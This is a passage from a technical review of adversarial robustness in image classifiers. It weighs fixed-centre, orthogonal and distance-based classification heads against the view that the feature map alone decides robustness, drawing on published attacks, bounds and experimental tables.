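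Two of their comparisons help show where this gain comes from. Centres placed at random on the same sphere gave 18.4%, so the spacing accounted for about 6 points. An earlier method from the same group, which uses the optimal centres as a fixed linear head but trains the features with softmax and cross-entropy, reached 9.7%. Fixing the head raised accuracy from 3.6% to 9.7%, and changing the loss raised it by another 15 points. The head is frozen in both cases, so the new loss can only have acted on the feature map, and most of the gain therefore doesn't come from the head, even if one takes these figures at face value.

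### An orthogonal head

Xu and colleagues keep the squared-distance loss and the equal lengths but place the weight vectors at right angles. They had found that the centres in the earlier construction form an upper triangular matrix, so with 64 features and ten classes, only the first ten entries of a centre can be nonzero, and the other 54 features don't help distinguish the classes. In a small experiment on MNIST with a linear feature map, adding features improved the accuracy of the orthogonal version but not that of a network with the earlier centres.

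Their head comes from a doubling rule. It starts with a single number and repeatedly builds a matrix of twice the size:

$$M^{(t)} = \begin{bmatrix} M^{(t-1)} & -M^{(t-1)} \\ M^{(t-1)} & \phantom{-}M^{(t-1)} \end{bmatrix}.$$

Six doublings give a 64 × 64 matrix whose columns are all perpendicular. If each column has length 10, every entry is 1.25 or −1.25, so all features get weights of the same size. The first ten columns become the class weight vectors and stay fixed during training. Any two of them are 14.1 apart, about 5% less than in the simplex arrangement. With 100 classes, the difference is only 0.5%.

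The training loss, apart from a constant factor, is

$$\alpha\,\|h(x) - w_y\|_2^2 + (1-\alpha) \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \|h(x+\delta) - w_y\|_2^2.$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the network trains only on clean images. Smaller values add adversarial training, using an attack designed to move the feature vector away from its class vector.

A ResNet-32 trained with $\alpha = 1$ classified 92.62% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly and 78.68% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. An ordinary network's accuracy fell to 0.00% under the same attack. If 78.68% were the ResNet-32's true robust accuracy, a network given a few minutes of ordinary training would beat the most robust model on RobustBench, which has 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack.

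### Distances in place of inner products

Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, attributes this fragility to the inner product itself. Wang replaced the linear head of a ResNet-34 for CIFAR-10 with one that assigns an image to the class whose average feature vector, or centroid, is nearest in $\ell_2$ distance. Neither network had adversarial training. Under a version of projected gradient descent from AutoAttack, the linear head's accuracy collapsed at very small perturbations, while the distance head's accuracy stayed high.

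To explain the difference, Wang compares how much each kind of score changes, relative to its own size, when the feature vector moves by $\eta$. For the inner product $w \cdot z$, the relative change is

$$S_{\text{lin}} = \frac{\|\eta\|\,|\cos\gamma|}{\|z\|\,|\cos\theta|},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between $z$ and $w$, and $\gamma$ the angle between $\eta$ and $w$. A distance $\|z - c\|$ can't change by more than $\|\eta\|$, by the triangle inequality. It is also at least $\|z\|\sin\theta'$, where $\theta'$ is the angle between $z$ and $c$, because that is how far $z$ lies from the line through $c$ and the origin. Hence

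$$S_{\text{dist}} \le \frac{\|\eta\|}{\|z\|\sin\theta'},$$

and the inner product is at least as sensitive as the distance whenever

$$\frac{|\cos\theta|}{\sin\theta'} \le |\cos\gamma|.$$

In a space with many dimensions, two random directions are nearly perpendicular, so the left side is close to zero and the condition almost always holds. Features are not random, so Wang measured the angles on the ImageNet validation set. In a ResNet-50 with a linear head, the angle between a feature vector and its own class's weight vector averaged 66.8° (standard deviation 5.6°), and the angle to other classes' weight vectors averaged 90.0° (standard deviation 3.0°). In a second ResNet-50, trained with a distance head, the corresponding averages were 74.3° and 101.3°.

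With these averages, the left side is about 0.41 for the correct class and about 0.05 for another class whose angle is one standard deviation from a right angle. An attacker who pushes the features straight along a weight vector makes $|\cos\gamma|$ equal to 1, so by this inequality the distance head is usually less sensitive. Wang thinks the lower sensitivity is also a drawback, because a score that responds weakly to an attack also responds weakly to real differences between classes.

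The measured angles leave room for a larger feature margin. Suppose that the class weight vectors are perpendicular and equal in length, and that the layer has no biases. A feature vector at 66.8° to its own class vector and 90° to another is then about 0.28 times its own length from the boundary between the two classes. If it were aligned with its class vector, the distance would be 0.71 times its length.

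### One classifier in two notations

The form of the rule can't be what makes the distance head more robust. Expanding the squared distance to a centroid $c_k$ gives

$$-\|z - c_k\|^2 = -\|z\|^2 + 2c_k \cdot z - \|c_k\|^2.$$

The first term is the same for every class, so it doesn't affect which score is highest. Choosing the nearest centroid is therefore the same as using a linear head with weights $2c_k$ and biases $-\|c_k\|^2$. The cells of this classifier are convex polyhedra, like those of any other linear head. Using the distance itself, as Wang does, instead of its square doesn't change which centroid is nearest.

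Pang and colleagues also use the translation in the other direction, to rewrite an ordinary head as a distance rule with centres $w_k/2$ and an extra constant for each class. If two networks with these heads differ in robustness, the cause must be how training shaped the features, where the centres are, or how large the scores are when an attack uses them. The size of the scores affects only the measurement of robustness.

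Wang's inequality compares the sensitivity of inner products with that of distances, and the two can differ greatly even when they classify every input identically. Suppose two centroids are at (10, 0) and (0, 10) and a feature vector is at (8, 1). Because the centroids have equal lengths, the larger inner product and the smaller distance always pick the same class. If the feature vector moves to (8, 2), its inner product with the second centroid rises from 10 to 20, or 100%, while its distance to that centroid falls from 12.0 to 11.3, or 6%. By Wang's measure, the inner product is more than 16 times as sensitive. But both rules have the same class boundary, and the feature vector's distance to it falls from 4.95 to 4.24 whichever rule is used.

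The relative change is large because a weight vector at nearly 90° to the feature vector gives a score near zero, and dividing by that score makes even a small change look large. Adding 100 to every logit would make all the relative changes small without changing any prediction. Whether an input crosses the decision boundary depends on the change in the gap between two scores, relative to the gap itself. Wang concedes that the analysis covers individual scores and leaves open the effect on the predicted class.

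The derivation also assumes that both heads receive the same feature vector and the same change $\eta$, but the measured angles come from two networks that Wang trained separately. Their feature maps may amplify the same change in the pixels by different amounts, and the inequality has no term for this amplification.

### A bound on features

A proposal from April 2026 shows how easily a statement about features can be mistaken for one about images. *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives each class its own block of features. With 512 features and 100 classes, each class gets five. The training loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty on the squared activity outside the correct class's block.

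They then prove a result that they label certified robustness. Assume that the feature vector $z$ of an image lies entirely in the block of its class $y$, and that each weight vector lies in the block of its own class. Then $w_k \cdot z = 0$ for every other class $k$, and no perturbation shorter than

$$\min_{k \ne y} \frac{w_y \cdot z}{\|w_y - w_k\|_2}$$

can change the prediction. The proof is correct, but the perturbation in it is added to $z$. The expression is simply the feature margin, in the special case where the other logits are zero. A certified radius for the image would also need a bound on how far a change in the pixels can move the features, and the result contains none.

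Their experiments fit this reading. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the method did better than ordinary training under random noise and the fast gradient sign method, but the two were about equal under 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Samanta and colleagues suggest that their geometry doesn't alter the local curvature enough to resist an iterative attack.

### How large logits stall an attack

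Fixed centres have a side effect on the attacks that researchers use to test them. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the logit of a wrong class $j$ is the probability $p_j$, and for the correct class it is $p_y - 1$. With one rival and a logit gap of $g$, both have the size

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{g}}.$$

This is 0.12 for a gap of 2 and about $2 \times 10^{-9}$ for a gap of 20. At a gap of 200 it is about $10^{-87}$, far below the smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can represent, so the computer stores zero. An $\ell_\infty$ attack uses only the signs of the gradients, so it can work with tiny gradients but not with zeros.

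Both designs produce gaps of this size by construction. A feature vector at the Max-Mahalanobis centre of its class has a squared distance of 0 to that centre and 222 to every other. A feature vector equal to its class's orthogonal vector, which has length 10, gives a logit of 100 for the correct class and 0 for the others.

One remedy is to divide the logits by a large constant before the attack, as Croce and Hein did with the model by Atzmon and colleagues. Another is to attack the logit gap directly. It shrinks at a rate that doesn't vanish as the gap grows, so it can't saturate in this way. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which Croce and Hein introduced for AutoAttack, goes one step further and removes the scale altogether:

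$$-\,\frac{f_y - \max_{j \ne y} f_j}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}},$$

where $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat image, with logits of 5, 3 and 0, the loss is −2/5 = −0.4. Multiplying all the logits by 100, or adding 100 to each, leaves it at −0.4. It becomes positive once another class overtakes the correct one.

Like cross-entropy, this loss only guides the search, and the robust accuracy comes from counting the images that end up misclassified. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that, for both losses, a classifier that an attacker can fool on nearly every input can have a lower worst-case loss than one that no permitted perturbation fools. They also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks in which the network with the lower cross-entropy under attack had the higher classification error.

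### What stronger attacks found

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-examined thirteen defences published at leading machine learning conferences and lowered the accuracy of every one. One was the fixed-centre network. Because its largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, they first divided the logits by a constant, which lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 24% to 18%. Saturation was therefore only part of the problem.

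Their second attack did not use the logits. For each wrong class, it searched for a perturbation that minimised the squared distance between the feature vector and the centre of that class. Accuracy fell below 0.5% with perturbations limited to 0.031, or about 8/255. A feature vector at its own class centre must move at least 7.45 units to leave its cell, but perturbations too small to see were evidently enough to move nearly all the feature vectors out of theirs.

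The published version of the paper by Pang and colleagues describes an adaptive attack, meaning one built for the particular defence, although Tramèr and colleagues write that the original paper tested none. The attack uses the same squared distance to a wrong class's centre as the one by Tramèr and colleagues, apart from a factor of one half. It reduced the model's accuracy to 26.6% after 50 steps, and Pang and colleagues report that 100 or 200 steps made little difference. The most likely explanation for the gap is that Tramèr and colleagues attacked every wrong class and counted an image as broken if any attempt succeeded, while a single targeted run tries only one class.

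Pang and colleagues had offered another kind of evidence against hidden weakness. They used SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs instead of by backpropagation. As they raised the number of samples behind each estimate from 128 to 8,192, accuracy fell from 57% to 37%. They concluded that the results were converging to those they had obtained with projected gradient descent, but the drop is equally consistent with an attack that would have kept improving.

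The second head that Tramèr and colleagues broke, designed by Verma and Swami, uses error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, a group of networks predicts the digits, and the classifier picks the class with the closest codeword. This is also a nearest-centre rule, with the predicted digits as features and the codewords as centres. The design is meant to force an attacker to corrupt several digits at once to reach another codeword.

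The original evaluation reported nearly 40% accuracy at an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.5, so the attack must have been failing. With colour values between 0 and 1, that limit lets an attacker turn every image into the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then exceed 10% on ten equally common classes. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the code, which applied a sigmoid (a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1), a logarithm, a softmax and another logarithm in turn, a sequence that is numerically very unstable.

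Removing the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and attacking the logit gap instead of the cross-entropy, lowered accuracy at a perturbation size of 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Attacking each wrong class separately, restarting five times and keeping any successful example found along the way lowered it further, to below 5%.

The orthogonal head also failed against stronger attacks in its own paper. Xu and colleagues found that the network trained on clean images had 78.68% accuracy under projected gradient descent but 0.00% under AutoAttack. With an $\ell_2$ limit of 0.5, its accuracy was 89.61% under projected gradient descent and 0.92% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. They still recommend this network as a temporary defence where computing power is scarce, because they say it resists most typical attacks. That advice is sound only if the attacker doesn't know about the stronger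 attacks, which are public and free to use.

An accuracy near zero at 8/255 means that almost every input margin is below 8/255, but fixed centres may still increase the margins somewhat within that range, as the larger perturbations under Carlini and Wagner's attack would suggest. Tramèr and colleagues similarly say that some versions of the techniques they broke may improve robustness. The creators of twelve of the thirteen defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the remaining team did not reply.

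Wang's experiment with the normally trained ResNet-34 has not passed a comparable test. It relies on a gradient attack, the same kind of attack that made the fixed-centre and orthogonal heads look robust. An attack that moves the features towards the centroid of each wrong class would be easy to add.

### Better heads on adversarially trained networks

Changing the head might still help a network that already has some real robustness. Pang and colleagues combined their centres with adversarial training and measured accuracy under 50 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. Accuracy rose from 53.9% to 55.0% when the training attacks were untargeted, and from 47.8% to 53.5% when they were targeted at a particular wrong class.

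With the second kind of training, the difference at 16/255 was much larger: the fixed-centre network scored 45.1% and the ordinary network 16.0%. Doubling the limit to 16/255 lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 32 points and the fixed-centre network's by only 8. Such a small drop suggests that the attack was weak, as it did for the error-correcting codes.

AutoAttack removed most of the advantage. The table combines Xu and colleagues' results for their own networks with the RobustBench entry for the adversarially trained fixed-centre model, all on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The projected gradient attack ran for 50 steps on the fixed-centre model and 20 on the others.

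| Head, with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Projected gradient descent | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.42% | 48.44% | 42.99% |
| Fixed centres | 80.89% | 55.00% | 43.48% |
| Orthogonal | 80.43% | 48.83% | 44.15% |

The fixed-centre model's lead over the ordinary one shrinks from more than 6 points to half a point, and the two models come from different training runs by different groups. The orthogonal head keeps a lead of 1.2 points within a single study. Xu and colleagues also varied the length of the weight vectors from 7 to 13. Six of the seven lengths gave between 43.48% and 44.15% under AutoAttack, and a length of 12 gave 40.06%. Length should not matter much, since the features can grow or shrink along with the weights. If the low result at 12 reflects ordinary variation between runs, the orthogonal head's 1.2-point lead is within that variation.

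The largest gains under a serious attack are Wang's. After finding that a plain distance head does poorly with many classes, Wang built a more complex one on top of published robust models, whose feature maps stay frozen. It processes images in batches:

1. The original linear head predicts a class for every image in the batch.
2. The feature vectors with the same predicted class are averaged into a batch prototype for that class.
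3. A learned linear layer mixes each batch prototype with a stable one, a running average of the class's features from training.
4. Each image goes to the class with the nearest mixed prototype.

The prediction for one image can therefore depend on the other images in the batch. By Wang's formula, a class has a batch prototype of zero if the linear head predicts it for no image in the batch. Training uses batches of 64 images, so at least 936 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes have a prototype of zero in each batch. When a small perturbation changes the linear head's prediction for an image, the prototypes also change abruptly, and a gradient computed just before the change is of little use.

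Wang recognised that this could hide weaknesses. In early experiments, a version with batch prototypes alone looked robust only because its jumps disrupted the attack, but adversarial images made for the linear head fooled it. For the final test, Wang therefore made adversarial images using two smoother stand-ins, the linear head and a version of the new head without jumps, and tried them on the real model. Wang also ran the gradient-free Square Attack and reported the worst result.

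Under this test, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 74.1% to 76.4% for the strongest of four models and from 58.0% to 63.6% for the weakest. Clean accuracy fell by 1.1 to 2.5 points. On CIFAR-100, the three gains in robust accuracy were 0.4, 0.8 and 1.8 points, and on ImageNet, at 4/255, the gains ranged from 1.5 to 2.7 points.

The test is also less thorough than the standard one because it uses a quarter of the CIFAR test images, runs 40 attack steps instead of 100, and leaves out FAB. Wang estimates that these changes raise every model's score by about the same amount, half a point. On 2,500 images, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 1 point, so the two smaller gains on CIFAR-100 could be due to chance, although testing both heads on the same images reduces the error of the difference. A greater concern is that the main attack makes its images for a stand-in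 and never follows the gradient of the real model. These images may miss weaknesses that only the new head has, which would raise only that head's score.

Wang also took the design apart on one ImageNet model:

| Head | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original linear head | 78.5% | 58.3% |
| Full design | 78.0% | 60.6% |
| Without the stable prototypes | 78.4% | 58.4% |
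| Without the learned mixing | 78.2% | 58.8% |
| Plain distance rule | 76.5% | 55.1% |
| Full design with inner products instead of distances | 73.1% | 55.3% |

On ImageNet, the plain distance rule, which Wang's theory describes, is 3.2 points less robust than the linear head it replaces. Robustness improves there only when the stable prototypes and the learned mixing are both present. On a CIFAR-100 model, the plain rule was 4.6 points more robust than the linear head, but only one attack was used, and it relied on cross-entropy.

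The last row seems to be evidence for distances, since the score drops 5.3 points when inner products replace them. But an inner product with a prototype is equivalent to a distance only if the head also has the bias $-\|c_k\|^2$. Wang's linear heads are written without biases. If this one had none, it favoured classes with long prototypes, which would easily explain its loss of almost 5 points in clean accuracy.

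The comparison also lacks a linear head given the same extra training. Wang adversarially fine-tuned the new head for one or two epochs and compared it with the original models as published. Fine-tuning the original head in the same way would show how much of the 1.5 to 2.7 points on ImageNet comes from the new design.

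## The view that the feature map decides and the head only measures

The fixed-centre network of Pang and colleagues failed even though its head was almost ideally arranged, because tiny changes to the pixels could still move its features across a class boundary. This failure is expected on the second view of the head, because the head receives only the feature vector. An attacker can therefore change the head's output only by moving that vector, and the feature map alone determines where it can move.

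### A guarantee for every head

Suppose that no permitted perturbation moves the feature vector of an image by more than $r$. Then every linear head under which the image has a feature margin above $r$ keeps its prediction. To prove this, let $\eta = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$. After the attack, the gap over any rival class $j$ is

$$(f_i - f_j) + (w_i - w_j)\cdot\eta \;\ge\; (f_i - f_j) - \|w_i - w_j\|_2\, r \;>\; 0.$$

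The first step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because the distance to the boundary with $j$ exceeds $r$. The argument uses no approximations and holds however the head was trained.

The opposite claim, that no head helps once the features move far, needs more care, because the features might move far in a direction that is irrelevant to the classes. Movement towards another class defeats every head. If an attacker can give a cat image exactly the feature vector of some dog image, every head must misclassify either the dog image or the altered cat image.

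The cells of a linear head are convex. If the head withstands every permitted perturbation of the cat image, its cat cell must therefore contain the convex hull of all the feature vectors those perturbations can produce. The same holds for the dog image and the dog cell. If the two hulls overlap, no linear head can withstand every attack on both images, whatever the lengths and angles of its weight vectors.

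### Bounds for new heads on old features

Practitioners often take a feature map that someone else has trained, freeze it, and train only a new linear head for their own task. This is called linear probing. Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022), in *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, proved the guarantee for this setting, along with a bound on the loss. For cross-entropy and $n$ test images, their bound is

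$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} - \mathcal{L} \;\le\; 2\max_k \|w_k\|_2 \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon} \|h(x_i+\delta) - h(x_i)\|_2 \;+\; C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\rho)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the expected loss under attack minus the expected loss on clean images. The average on the right is the feature shift, which one can measure on unlabelled images before choosing a task. The last term accounts for sampling error. The bound holds with probability at least $1-\rho$ if the loss never exceeds $C$ and the images are an independent sample not used in training. With 10,000 images and $\rho = 0.05$, the last term is about 1.4% of $C$.

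This bound depends on the head through the length of its longest weight vector, which is a poor measure. In the three-class example, adding (0, 100) to every weight vector changes no prediction but raises the factor $2\max_k\|w_k\|_2$ from about 7 to 200. For an image of class $y$, $\max_j \|w_j - w_y\|_2$ can replace this factor, because cross-entropy depends only on the logit gaps and can't change by more than the largest change in any of them. The replacement is never larger than the original factor, and the shift in the example leaves it at about 3.

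Yang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2024), in *Spectral regularization for adversarially-robust representation learning*, bounded the input margin itself. Any perturbation of length at most $R$ that changes the class from $i$ to $j$ satisfies

$$\|\delta\|_2 \;\ge\; \frac{f_i - f_j}{\|w_i - w_j\|_2} \cdot \frac{1}{\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le R}\|J(x')\|_2}.$$

The bound is the feature distance divided by a cap on the gain, the largest factor by which the Jacobian stretches any vector at any point within $R$ of the image. The cap does not depend on the head. If the head has no biases, the feature distance equals the length of $z$ times the cosine of its angle to $w_i - w_j$, so no head can make that distance larger than the length of $z$. Yang and colleagues therefore concentrate on the Jacobian, which is also the only part of the bound they can control before anyone has chosen a task.

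### Freezing one part and changing the other

Nern and colleagues tested their theory on two adversarially trained networks from RobustBench, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. They froze each feature map, trained new heads on clean images from three other datasets, and attacked the resulting classifiers with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Fashion-MNIST contains small grayscale pictures of clothing, and Intel Image contains photographs of six kinds of scene. The last column gives the share of test images whose feature margin exceeded the largest feature shift the attack found.

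| Feature map and limit | New task | Feature shift | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Margin above shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | CIFAR-10 | 0.98 | 70.9% | 42.2% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 2.11 | 84% | 56.2% | 10.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Intel Image | 1.05 | 78.5% | 56.8% | 26.3% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | CIFAR-10 | 15.7 | 92% | 16% | 0.1% |
| ImageNet, 1/255 | Fashion-MNIST | 53.2 | 87% | 0% | 0% |
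| ImageNet, 1/255 | Intel Image | 2.75 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 56.2% |

The first three rows are the best evidence for the second view. The new heads were trained without adversarial images, yet the networks kept 42% to 57% robust accuracy at a perturbation limit where ordinary networks score close to zero. Nern and colleagues also cite the reverse observation by Zhang and colleagues, that predictors built on non-robust features are not robust. Every image with a margin above the measured shift survived the attack, as the theory predicts. This doesn't prove that those images are robust, since an attack may miss the perturbation that moves the features furthest.

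The ImageNet feature map stayed robust on scenery but not on the two collections of small images, which Nern and colleagues had enlarged to 256 × 256 pixels. Its features shifted 12 and 42 times as far on these collections as on ImageNet. A feature map's robustness evidently depends on the images, so "a robust encoder" is shorthand for one that is robust on images like those in its training set.

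In the same study, Nern and colleagues ran nearly the opposite experiment, in which the feature map changed but the head hardly did. After training the new head, they unfroze the feature map and continued training all layers on clean images.

| Feature map and task | Layers trained | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Feature shift | Longest weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Head only | 70.9% | 42.2% | 0.98 | 4.40 |
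| CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10 | Head, then all | 93.9% | 1.4% | 6.44 | 4.42 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | Head only | 87.2% | 0% | 53.2 | 2.02 |
| ImageNet to Fashion-MNIST | Head, then all | 95.6% | 73.9% | 5.1 | 2.06 |

Robust accuracy fell by 41 points in one case and rose by 74 in the other. Both times, the head's longest weight vector changed in length by at most 2%, while the feature shift changed by a factor of 6 to 10 in the direction the second view predicts. The head wasn't frozen, so it may have changed in other ways, but a change in its scale can't explain either result.

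Nern and colleagues also changed the head while keeping the features fixed. Adding a penalty on the squared weights cut the longest weight vector for the first task from 4.4 to 2.1 and the rise in cross-entropy under attack from 0.74 to 0.46. They present this as a reason to regularise the head, but the smaller rise in loss is no evidence of greater robustness, because halving every number in a head also shrinks the logit gaps and the changes in them without altering any prediction. Relative to the length of the weight vector, the rise grew slightly, from 0.08 to 0.11. They give no robust accuracies for the regularised heads.

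Yang and colleagues compared two penalties that differ only in whether they include the head. Each sums the squares of the layers' largest stretching factors. On a toy problem with four points in the plane, the penalty on all layers mostly shrank the head, failed to control the feature layer, and barely moved the class boundary. Penalizing only the feature map widened the margin. The rescaling freedom explains the difference, since a network can lower a penalty on the head by shrinking the head and making its features larger.

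They then trained small networks on MNIST, discarded the heads, and fitted new ones by logistic regression on the frozen features. Networks whose feature maps had received the second penalty still had the largest average distance to an adversarial example, with no loss of accuracy. They also trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10. All these networks reached about 96% accuracy but differed widely in robustness. The most robust had a penalty on the feature map during the original training and none afterwards, though the feature maps also changed a little during adaptation. All the distances are $\ell_2$ distances found with an attack that uses only the predicted classes, so they may be well above the true input margins. Yang and colleagues do not report accuracy at a fixed perturbation limit.

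### Feature maps trained without the final head

If the feature map decides how vulnerable a network is, it should be possible to make the network more robust before it has a head. Yang and colleagues tried this with Barlow Twins, a method that learns features from unlabelled images. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without labels, with and without their penalty, and then fitted a logistic regression to the features. The penalty slightly raised both accuracy and the average distance, with the clearest gain among the most vulnerable images. They call the improvement limited, so the result supports the principle more than it provides a working defence.

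Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trace fragility to the way in which ordinary training arranges the features. They train one layer at a time and freeze it before starting on the next. The loss for each layer combines cross-entropy with the term

$$\left|\frac{d_F}{d_B} - \alpha\right|,$$

where $d_F$ is the total squared distance between feature vectors of different classes, $d_B$ is the total within classes, and $\alpha$ is a chosen target. The cross-entropy comes from a temporary head with random weights that never change. Only when all the hidden layers are finished do they train a real head.

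On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, networks trained in this way lost accuracy more slowly than an ordinarily trained one under random noise and the fast gradient sign method, and classifiers on deeper layers held up better than those on earlier ones. These tests are weak because the networks use the tanh activation, which flattens out for large inputs and can leave a single-step attack with little gradient to follow. Like the centre loss of Pang and colleagues, the loss also measures how clean images lie relative to each other without limiting how far a perturbed image can move.

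*Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) seems at first to contradict the second view. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne trained 48 small MNIST networks, 45 of them adversarially with three kinds of single-step attack at five strengths, and the other three on clean images. They measured how far an attack moved the output of the last hidden layer, relative to the typical distance between clean images, using a three-dimensional embedding rather than the original 64 dimensions for both distances. The networks trained on what they call the $\ell_\infty$ attack lost the least accuracy when tested on that same attack, but had the largest displacement of the three adversarially trained groups. They conclude that accuracy and geometry can rank the same defences in opposite orders.

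The reversal comes from testing each network on a different attack. Their $\ell_\infty$ attack divides the gradient by its largest entry, so only that entry moves by the full $\varepsilon$. At the same nominal strength, it cost an undefended network 5.5 points of accuracy, while the fast gradient sign method cost it 23.2. When all the networks face the fast gradient sign method at the highest strength, the two measures agree:

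| Training | Loss of accuracy | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.6 points | 0.414 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 72.1 points | 0.300 |
| Fast gradient sign method | 32.6 points | 0.206 |

Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks differ in difficulty. They also point out that displacement and loss of accuracy don't change in proportion. The second group reduces displacement by over half as much as the third does, but reduces the loss of accuracy by less than a third as much. One would expect this if the direction of the movement matters as well as its length.

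### Feature compression

The accounts so far assume that features can move a long way. In *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024) try to explain why small changes to the input are enough. They argue that a classifier bases its decision on a few directions in the input that capture only a small part of the difference between the classes, so an attacker needs to cancel only that part.

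Their main theorem concerns linear networks. Draw $d$ random vectors $a_1, \dots, a_d$ whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and form the $2^d$ inputs

$$x = z_1a_1 + z_2a_2 + \dots + z_da_d, \qquad z_k = \pm 1.$$

The class of $x$ is the sign $z_d$. A linear network's output is $w \cdot x$ for some vector $w$. Suppose this output is exactly $z_d$ for each of these inputs. Changing any of the first $d-1$ signs does not change the output, so $w$ must be perpendicular to $a_1, \dots, a_{d-1}$, and $w \cdot a_d$ must equal 1. The $d-1$ vectors perpendicular to $w$ span all but one dimension of the space, so $w$ has only one possible direction.

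Let $s$ be the length of the component of $a_d$ along this direction. Then $w$ has length $1/s$, and every input is at distance $s$ from the boundary. Here $s$ is the absolute value of a single standard normal variable, typically below 1, while $a_d$ has a length of about $\sqrt{d}$. With high probability, the distance between the nearest inputs of different classes is also proportional to $\sqrt{d}$. A classifier that picks the class of the nearest of the $2^d$ inputs can therefore tolerate perturbations that grow with $\sqrt{d}$, while the linear network tolerates only a constant amount. The predicted ratio between the two is $s/\|a_d\|$, or roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$.

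Gao and colleagues trained linear networks on such data with $d = 12$ and measured the cosine of the angle between the network's direction and $a_d$, which should equal this ratio. In nine of ten networks that classified every input correctly, the cosine was between 0.17 and 0.60 and within about 0.05 of the prediction. In another 18 networks that had reached the predicted direction, the cosine averaged 0.36, compared with a predicted 0.33.

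The tenth network had a predicted ratio of 0.07 and a cosine of 0.78. It learned a direction almost perpendicular to the predicted one and still classified all 4,096 inputs correctly, with an average distance to the boundary about ten times the theoretical limit. So a linear classifier can be correct without being as fragile as the theory predicts. The theorem applies only when the outputs are exactly 1 or −1, so it doesn't cover a network that only gets the signs right.

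For nonlinear networks, the corresponding quantity is the cosine between the gradient of the logit gap and the straight line from an image to the nearest image of another class. Along this line, the gap changes at a rate equal to the gradient's length times the cosine, while an attacker who follows the gradient changes it at a rate equal to the gradient's full length. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, the length of the attacker's path is roughly the length of the line times the average cosine.

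The fit is looser on real images. Gao and colleagues took five MNIST images of a 7 and erased part of the stroke in each until the network classified it as a 1. They treated half the distance between the original and the edited image as the perturbation that an ideal classifier should withstand. The cosines were 0.22 to 0.33, but the attacks needed 25% to 82% of that half-distance. For an ImageNet network, they compared four photographs of English springers with the nearest photographs of Afghan hounds. The cosines they list along the lines between the paired photographs are at most 0.02 in absolute value, and the attacks needed 6% to 8% of half the distance. Predictions that also used the measured length of the gradient were closer, so the angle is only part of the explanation.

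The small ImageNet cosines could also have a simpler explanation. Two photographs of different dogs differ mainly in pose, lighting and background, most of which any good classifier should ignore. Small cosines are therefore likely even in a robust network, but Gao and colleagues did not measure a robust network for comparison. A later summary of the work has a more cautious title, *Feature Compression May Be the Root Cause of Adversarial Fragility* (2026).

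Feature compression also doesn't show whether the feature map or the head is responsible. The direction in the theorem is the product of the hidden layers' matrices and the difference between the two output weight vectors. In a linear network, one can multiply the hidden layers' output by any invertible matrix and undo it in the head without changing the function, so the compression is a property of the whole network.

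### Two heads on the same features

The main objection to this view is that the head selects the directions $w_i - w_j$, and the feature map amplifies input changes more along some directions than others. Two heads on the same features can therefore differ in robustness even if they have the same feature margin.

Suppose that the feature map is $h(x) = (10x_1, x_2)$ and that there is one input of each class, (0.2, 2) and (−0.2, −2). Their feature vectors are (2, 2) and (−2, −2). Three heads without biases all classify both correctly:

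| Weight difference | Feature margin | Gain | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 10 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 2.83 | 7.11 | 0.40 |

The first two heads have the same feature margin, but the second is ten times as robust. The third has the largest feature margin possible here, but its input margin is only a fifth of the second head's. A perturbation of size 0.3 can move the features by 3 units, so the general guarantee for all heads does not cover any of these three, although the second and third would keep their predictions.

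The same effect appears in the results of Nern and colleagues. With the CIFAR-100 feature map, 42.2% of the CIFAR-10 images survived the attack, but only 13.4% had a feature margin above the shift. Most of the surviving images therefore had features that could move further than the distance to the boundary, but apparently not straight towards it. The results with the ImageNet feature map were similar. When the CIFAR-10 images were enlarged to 128 × 128 pixels instead of 256 × 256, the feature shift fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, while robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%.

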